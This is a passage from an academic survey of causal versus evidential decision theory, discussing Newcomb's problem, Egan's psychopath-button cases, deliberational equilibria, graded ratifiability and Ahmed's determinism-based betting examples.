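Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pushing is wrong, but it troubles him that the agent can foresee regretting whichever decision she makes. He thinks a rational person should never be in that position. A two-boxer doesn't foresee regret, because taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better after she has decided to do it.

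He supports a related principle by comparing your future self, once she has learned more, to a better-informed friend whose advice you should take, like the one in Nozick's argument for two-boxing. The value you give an act now should therefore equal the value you expect to give it then. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, since an evidentialist prefers taking one box but knows she would stop preferring it if she looked inside.

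Arntzenius's remedy is to require that a rational agent's credences be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. He calls her final credences about what she will do a mixed decision. The term usually means letting a chance device choose, but he points out that people rarely have one to hand, and that having one would change their options. He uses decision theory to evaluate the final credences and no longer to determine which acts are rational, which he admits is odd.

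At least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent revises her credences continuously, so that small differences in her initial credences make only small differences to her revised ones. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

A decision problem can also have several equilibria. In a companion to Death in Damascus, Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves a cake in the city she predicts the agent will choose, with the same reliability. If cake is worth 10 and the agent has credence a that she will choose Aleppo, then U(Aleppo) = 1 + 5a and U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a. She is in equilibrium if she is sure of Damascus (worth 9), sure of Aleppo (worth 6), or has credence 0.8 in Aleppo (when each city is worth 5). Under Skyrms's dynamics, an agent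 whose credence in Aleppo starts above 0.8 ends up there. Arntzenius instead says that an ideally rational agent is in the best equilibrium, which here means Damascus. But 9 and 6 are exactly the values EDT gives the two cities, so he is using the news value of a decision to choose between equilibria, which a causalist may find uncomfortable.

Joyce thinks CDT already requires deliberation of this kind. He compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already has. The player can calculate her chances without looking, but it would be foolish to act on them when she could easily look first. Similarly, the discovery that pushing has the higher utility is evidence that Egan's agent can easily take into account. It makes her more likely to push, and so more likely to be a psychopath. So CDT, as Joyce understands it, never recommends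 pushing on the basis of the initial 8.9.

His main example is Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion. Of these, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss. Only 10% of the others can, and they always hit. Shooting is initially worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Deliberation ends when your credence that you have the lesion reaches 0.25, where shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting.

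At that point, Joyce says, you may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin. You will regret shooting or refraining, but he denies that this rules either out, because your present utilities already take the regret into account. The Button illustrates his point. In equilibrium, the agent has credence 10/99 that she will decide to push, after which pushing would be worth −89 to her. She has credence 89/99 that she will decide not to, after which it would be worth 10. The average is

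(10/99) × (−89) + (89/99) × 10 = 0

which is what pushing is worth to her now. So Arntzenius's principle about future values is satisfied. His story of the friend supports nothing stronger, because her possible future selves disagree: one would advise her not to push and the other to push. On this point Joyce has the better argument.

### Is it permissible to push?

Joyce's conclusion will not satisfy those who think pushing is plainly wrong, because the average above includes the case in which the agent doesn't push. If she pushes, that case is ruled out, and she then thinks it 90% likely that she is killing herself.

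Joyce replies that psychologists have found many stable, widely shared intuitions about choice that are mistaken. People tend to prefer the status quo, for example, and not shooting looks like the status quo. He changes the story so that the despot is on his way to murder ten innocent people, and finds that some readers are then less comfortable letting the despot live. He also argues that even if nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, nearly everyone who refrains passes up an excellent chance to kill the despot.

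This has some force in Murder Lesion, where a third of those who shoot hit their target and Egan concedes that intuitions differ. It is less convincing for the Button, where the intuition is more widespread and fear of dying for a modest gain does not look like a bias towards the status quo.

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, questions whether a rational agent could be in the situation Egan describes. If pushing were rational and the agent knew she was rational, she would expect to push, and so could not be confident that she was not a psychopath. He thinks she should end up undecided. But people face choices before they have thought them through, and Egan can ask what they should do then.

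Being undecided is itself hard to understand. Arif Ahmed asks how someone can be about 90% confident that she will not push when she is indifferent between pushing and not, unless she has given up her agency. Schwarz answers that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat from one, and can then be confident that it will, while remaining indifferent. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the donkey, unlike her, can settle on one option without making the other look better. Schwarz also suggests that some process below the level of conscious reasoning chooses for the undecided agent. This answers Ahmed's question, but implies that she has only partial control over what she does. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively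 sides with Joyce.

### Ahmed's argument for pushing

Ahmed, a critic of CDT, defends it against Egan's cases. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argued that if Newcomb's problem does not refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Push the Button* (2012) supports this with an argument from transitivity. It adds a second button, B, to Egan's original button, A. B also kills all psychopaths, but pushing it is no evidence that the agent is one, and it carries a fee of, say, 1 unit of utility.

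- If the choice is between B and doing nothing, B is worth 0.01 × (−101) + 0.99 × 9 = 7.9, so everyone should agree to push it.
- If the agent must push either A or B, A is better by 1 whether or not she is a psychopath. The choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer should push A.
- If A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A is better than doing nothing.

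The last comparison is Egan's original choice, so two-boxers should push the button.

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts the link but draws the opposite conclusion, that two-boxing is irrational because pushing is. He points out that a two-boxer can say beforehand that taking both boxes will get her more than the alternative would, whatever the opaque box contains. Someone about to push Egan's button cannot say anything like that. A two-boxer could use this difference to explain why she takes both boxes but does not push, though she would still have to answer Ahmed's argument.

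Schwarz objects that the value of pushing A changes with the other options. An agent who follows CDT and must push either A or B will expect to push A. Her credence that she is a psychopath is then 0.9, and A and B are worth −89 and −90. If her choice is instead between pushing A and doing nothing, she ends up undecided and A is worth 0. Ahmed's three comparisons therefore use different credences, so transitivity does not connect them. This seems to answer Ahmed for agents who keep track of their own deliberation. It does not help someone who applies CDT to fixed initial credences, and she should accept that pushing is rational.

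### Graded ratifiability

A more direct repair would evaluate each act using the credences the agent would have after choosing it. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) in Lewis's formula gives V(A), the evidential value, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that the repair has the same result if one states CDT with conditionals. Whenever the agent does A, "if I did A, S would result" is true exactly when S is true. Her credence in the conditional, given A, is therefore P(S | A), which in Newcomb's problem is 0.9 for one-boxing and the million. Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's conditionals about chances. Anyone who wants to take both boxes but not press the button must therefore use her future credences in some other way.

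Gallow does this by asking how much better or worse an act would be than its alternative, on the supposition that she chooses it:

I(A, B) = Σ_K P(K | A) · [u(A & K) − u(B & K)]

In a choice between two acts, A and B, an agent should prefer A if I(A, B) is greater than I(B, A). David James Barnett independently defends the same rule, which he calls "graded ratifiability" because it measures how far an act falls short of being ratifiable. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Ralph Wedgwood had already designed a related theory to fit Egan's cases.

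| Problem | Act and its advantage if chosen | Alternative and its advantage if chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes: +1,000 | One box: −1,000 |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo: −2 | Damascus: −8 |
| Psychopath Button | Not pushing: −10 | Pushing: −89 |

The rule favors the act in the middle column each time, so it combines two-boxing with not pressing the button. It avoids Fusco's result because it uses the same credences to value both acts before subtracting. It also gives the answer Egan wanted in Gupta's example, because smoking a cigar has an advantage of 9 over smoking nothing if chosen, while smoking nothing has an advantage of only 1.

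But with three options, the rule can lead to circular preferences. Gallow imagines boxes P, Q and R, of which the agent may take one. A predictor put $50 in R if it predicted P, $150 in P if it predicted Q, and $100 in Q if it predicted R. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to have predicted either of the other boxes. Under the rule, the agent prefers P to Q by 115, Q to R by 80, and R to P by 15. Barnett accepts such cycles. Gallow thinks they are irrational, so he has the agent keep her preferences in order of strength, dropping any that would complete a cycle. She then ranks P above Q and Q above R.

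Gallow acknowledges that his theory sometimes favors an act even though some alternative would do more good in every possible state. He thinks such an act can be rational in unusual cases. But the most familiar argument for two-boxing is that it does better whatever the opaque box contains. A two-boxer who adopts Gallow's theory can no longer treat such arguments as always decisive.

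## Ahmed's case for evidential decision theory

Arif Ahmed rejects the dominance argument for two-boxing. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he argues that beliefs about causes have no role of their own in rational choice. He begins the preface by calling causality "a pointless superstition".

Ahmed argues that EDT is simpler because it needs only conditional credences, and that causal theorists therefore have to show that considering causes leads to better choices. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, agrees that EDT is conceptually simpler but denies that CDT depends on any special metaphysics of causation, because a causal theorist can just ask what would happen if she chose each option. Schwarz seems right about this, so Ahmed's case rests mainly on his examples.

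The usual everyday counterexamples to EDT involve a common cause, such as a gene that leads to both smoking and cancer. Ahmed answers them with the tickle defence, but he accepts one realistic kind of Newcomb problem, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob can each take or leave $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. Let q be Alice's credence that Bob will choose as she does, whichever option she chooses. Under EDT, leaving the money is worth 1,000,000q and taking it is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, so she should leave it if q is above 0.5005. Under CDT, she should take it, because her choice has no influence on his. Neither answer is obviously wrong, so Ahmed needs cases where CDT clearly gives the wrong answer.

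### Betting on the Past

Ahmed's main examples assume determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In the draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the agent believes she is free to take either of two bets, but also that the past contains a determining cause of whichever one she takes. The bets concern the proposition P that the past determined her to take Bet 2.

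| | P true | P false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

She has no influence over the past, so CDT evaluates both bets using her present credence p in P. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for any value of p, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2.

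The deliberational replies to Egan do not help causal decision theory here. If the agent becomes sure that she will take Bet 1, p falls to 0, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth −10. If she becomes sure that she will take Bet 2, p rises to 1, so Bet 1 is worth 10 and Bet 2 is worth 1. Bet 1 is worth more at every value of p, so it is the only ratifiable option.

Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the straightforward causalist answer that someone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 but would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2. He compares this bettor to someone facing an infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, who would still give up a sure $1,000 by taking one box. The comparison is fair, but it could just as well persuade a reader to take one box when the predictor is infallible.

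### Betting on the Laws

In an example from 2013, Alice is confident of a deterministic system of laws, L. She must either affirm or deny L, and she cares only about speaking the truth, which is worth 1 to her. Suppose her credence in L is 0.9 whichever she does. Under EDT, affirming L then has a value of 0.9 and denying it has a value of 0.1.

CDT gives a different answer on Lewis's view that, if Alice had chosen otherwise, the past would have been the same and a small breach of the laws would have occurred. Suppose L is true and Alice affirms it. The past and L together guarantee that she affirms it, so if she had denied L, L would have been false and her denial true. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had affirmed L, L would again have been false, and so her affirmation would have been false too.

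Let a be her credence that she will affirm L, and assume that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did.

| | Credence | If she affirmed L, she would speak | If she denied L, she would speak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L true, she affirms it | 0.9a | truly | truly |
| L true, she denies it | 0.9(1 − a) | falsely | falsely |
| L false | 0.1 | falsely | truly |

Affirming L is worth 0.9a and denying it is worth 0.9a + 0.1. So under CDT, Alice should deny L even though she is 90% confident that it is true, however sure she becomes that she will affirm it.

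A causal theorist could give up Lewis's view and say that, had Alice acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees that this gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases, but he constructs another bet where it gives the wrong one. The payoffs are those of Betting on the Past, but P now states that the laws, combined with the exact state the world was actually in yesterday, require Alice to take Bet 2. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, P would have had the same truth value too, so CDT again recommends Bet 1.

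The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains how the problem arises. Alice controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But under determinism, only one of her options is compatible with both.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned Ahmed's examples into a more general problem. Alice can raise her hand or keep it down, and she is confident of a deterministic theory D. She considers two decisions:

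- Raising her hand is a bet that D is true, and keeping it down is an equal bet that D is false. It seems that she should raise it.
- H states that past conditions were of a kind that, given D, lead her to raise her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist should keep it down.

Elga proved that no way of supposing the acts supports both answers if it gives no credence to impossible combinations. On the supposition that Alice raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H is at least as likely as D. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false, so H is no more likely than D is to be false. Suppose she gives D credence 0.9 on either supposition, which makes betting on it the better choice. H then has a credence of at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most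 0.1 if she keeps it down. In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she should raise her hand, which is equivalent to taking one box. Other credences may produce a smaller gap, but a large enough prize will always outweigh the $1,000.

### Amending causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose that an agent evaluating an act should ignore any outcome she is certain the act could bring about only by breaking the laws of nature. In Betting on the Past, this removes the $10 win from Bet 1 and the $10 loss from Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so the amended theory recommends Bet 2.

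It still gives the wrong answer in Betting on the Laws, and the same two philosophers offer two further remedies in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One is to allow impossible worlds, so that the nearest world where Alice acts otherwise keeps both the past and the laws, although together they contradict her act. This escapes Elga's proof but requires her to base her choice on contradictory situations. According to Kment, the other remedy implies that Betting on the Laws, as Ahmed describes it, is not a genuine decision. The remedy's defenders must then explain why the case looks like one.

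Kment argues that none of these changes is enough. Suppose a coin with a 0.6 chance of tails was tossed yesterday, and let P now be the proposition that the past determined Alice to take Bet B. Alice, who is certain of determinism, can take Bet A, which pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, or Bet B, which pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she takes Bet A, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, and her probability of winning is 0.4. If she takes Bet B, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, and her probability of winning is 0.6. Yet CDT values Bet A higher, at 0.6p + 0.4 compared with 0.6p for Bet B, where p is her credence in P. Sandgren and Williamson's rule removes nothing here, because either bet could win or lose without a breach of the laws.

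Kment's own theory combines CDT and EDT. He thinks an agent should hold fixed everything her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Let D_A mean that facts outside her influence settle whether she does A, and let ◇A mean that they leave A possible. The value of A is then

U(A) = P(D_A | ◇A) · V(A | D_A) + P(not-D_A | ◇A) · U_c(A | not-D_A)

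where V is evidential value and U_c is ordinary causal expected utility. An agent who is sure that such facts settle her choice follows EDT, and one who is sure they do not follows CDT. Kment's theory recommends Bet 2 and Bet B, and it tells Alice to affirm L unless her evidence for L is of an unusual kind.

The drawback is that she must sometimes take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and her credence that the opaque box contains the million is 0.5. If she is sure that the past gives one of the options a chance of 0.9999, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she is sure that the past settles her choice completely, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences jump too, since the million becomes 99% likely on the assumption that one-boxing is possible, but this explanation doesn't make the jump in values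 much easier to accept.

A worse problem for two-boxers is that Kment's formula can recommend one-boxing even when the agent is fairly sure that the past leaves her choice open. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and gives only 0.1 credence to the hypothesis that the past settles her choice. The formula then values one-boxing at about 526,000 and two-boxing at about 475,000. With the other figures unchanged, it recommends two-boxing only if she is at least 99.8% sure that the past leaves her choice open.

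### Defending the theory as it stands

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce defended CDT's choice of Bet 1. He argued that if determinism is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so she is not really making a decision. She should therefore compare the options on the assumption that determinism is false. Both bets are then open to her, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false.

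Kment doubts that determinism would prevent a real decision, since the past might determine what someone does by determining how she decides. He also describes a bet for which Joyce's reasoning would be disastrous:

| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

Someone who ignored the possibility of determinism would bet against it to gain $1, even if she were 99% confident that it was true. This is a strong objection, because what she wins or loses depends on whether determinism is true, and Joyce would have her ignore the possibility that it is.

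Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses deliberation to answer Elga. Alice may begin both of Elga's problems with the same credences, but the prizes affect what she expects to do, and so what she thinks D predicts. By the time she acts, she is confident of H in the bet on D and doubtful of it in the Newcomb problem. Elga's proof concerns a single set of credences, so Fusco thinks Alice can bet on D and still take both boxes. If Alice faced both problems at once, she would have to add up the prizes, and the result would be a Newcomb problem only if the sure $1,000 exceeded the stake on D.

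This reply does not seem to work. Fusco accepts that two-boxing has the higher causal utility whatever Alice's credences are, which must include the credences she has once she has settled on betting on D. Elga's proof then implies that betting on D is not the better option on those credences either.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

Ahmed also defends the oldest argument for one-boxing, which evidentialists put as the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Everyone can foresee that one-boxers will end up richer on average, so Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option.

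As Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, two-boxers usually reply that one-boxers do better without choosing better. Most one-boxers find a million in the opaque box, which most two-boxers never had the chance to get. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth someone creates in the long run, rather than how much she ends up with, and two-boxers do better by that measure. The averages alone will not settle the matter, because evidentialists compare people who choose differently, while causalists compare the options open to one person.

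Arntzenius tries to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. In his example, Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, then under EDT a bet on the Red Sox is worth $2 and one on the Yankees $1. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −$1 and −$2. If she follows EDT, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius says that a follower of CDT would stay 90% confident that the Yankees will win, bet on them every time and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

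Ahmed and Price reply in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that the example is subtly incoherent. The causal theorist's credences are hard to defend. Once she hears that she will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. To stay 90% confident in the Yankees, she must be 90% confident that she will bet on the Red Sox, though she never does. Arntzenius assumes that she has no credences about her own bets, but his deliberational theory requires them.

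In his book, Ahmed adds that the average over all games stops being relevant once Mary has more specific information. He compares her to someone deciding whether to have a medical check-up. Of the people who have one on a Monday, 90% fall ill that week, compared with 10% of those who do not, because people tend to go when they already feel unwell. Someone who has had dizzy spells all weekend should not skip the check-up on the basis of these figures.

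Ahmed makes the same reply to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Arntzenius points out that people who take only one box even when they can see money in both end up richer than followers of causal or evidential decision theory. Ahmed agrees that taking both is rational here, since among people who can see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. His position is consistent, but two-boxers can cast him as the better-informed friend in Nozick's argument, since he too would advise taking both boxes whatever he saw in the opaque one.

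### Dicing with Death

Another of Ahmed's examples, from "Dicing with Death" (2014), does not depend on determinism. It gives the agent in Death in Damascus a way to become unpredictable. In Soares and Levinstein's version, from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), she values her life at $1,000 and can travel to either city for free. Death perfectly predicts any choice she makes herself, but for $1 she can buy a truly random coin and use it to pick the city, which gives her an even chance of survival.

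The coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 under both EDT and CDT. Under EDT, choosing a city herself is worth nothing, since she is sure to die, so EDT recommends the coin. Under CDT, if d is her credence that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo has a causal utility of 1,000d and staying in Damascus has 1,000(1 − d). At least one of these is 500 or more, so CDT never recommends the coin. Soares and Levinstein respond with functional decision theory, under which she should choose as if she were setting the output of a decision procedure that Death also runs to predict her. This theory therefore recommends the coin.

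This is perhaps Ahmed's most convincing example, because refusing to spend $1 on an even chance of survival looks plainly foolish. But it does not show that causal beliefs are irrelevant, because graded ratifiability, the rule that Gallow and Barnett defend, also favors the coin. If she chooses the coin and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the coin is worth only $1 less than going to a particular city. If she chooses a city herself, that choice is worth $499 less than the coin.

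### Choices in sequence

Two-boxers often say that a one-boxer knows she could have done better. Ahmed thinks this commits them to the principle that it is irrational to choose an option if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have left one better off. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the principle for sequences.

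His example, Newcomb-Insurance, has two stages. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
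| --- | --- | --- |
| Two boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Two boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, a follower of CDT will bet "right" at the second stage. Whether she took one box or both at the first stage, she would have been $50 better off making the other choice and betting "wrong", whatever the prediction.

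Weirich replies that CDT can apply the principle to single choices only. An agent directly controls the option in front of her, but she controls a sequence only indirectly, through the choices that make it up. The sequence is therefore rational if each choice in it is. This answers Ahmed's charge of inconsistency but has a drawback. If the agent could bind herself in advance to a whole sequence, CDT would recommend avoiding any sequence that does $50 worse whatever the prediction. She should therefore be willing to pay to stop herself from later making the bet that CDT recommends.
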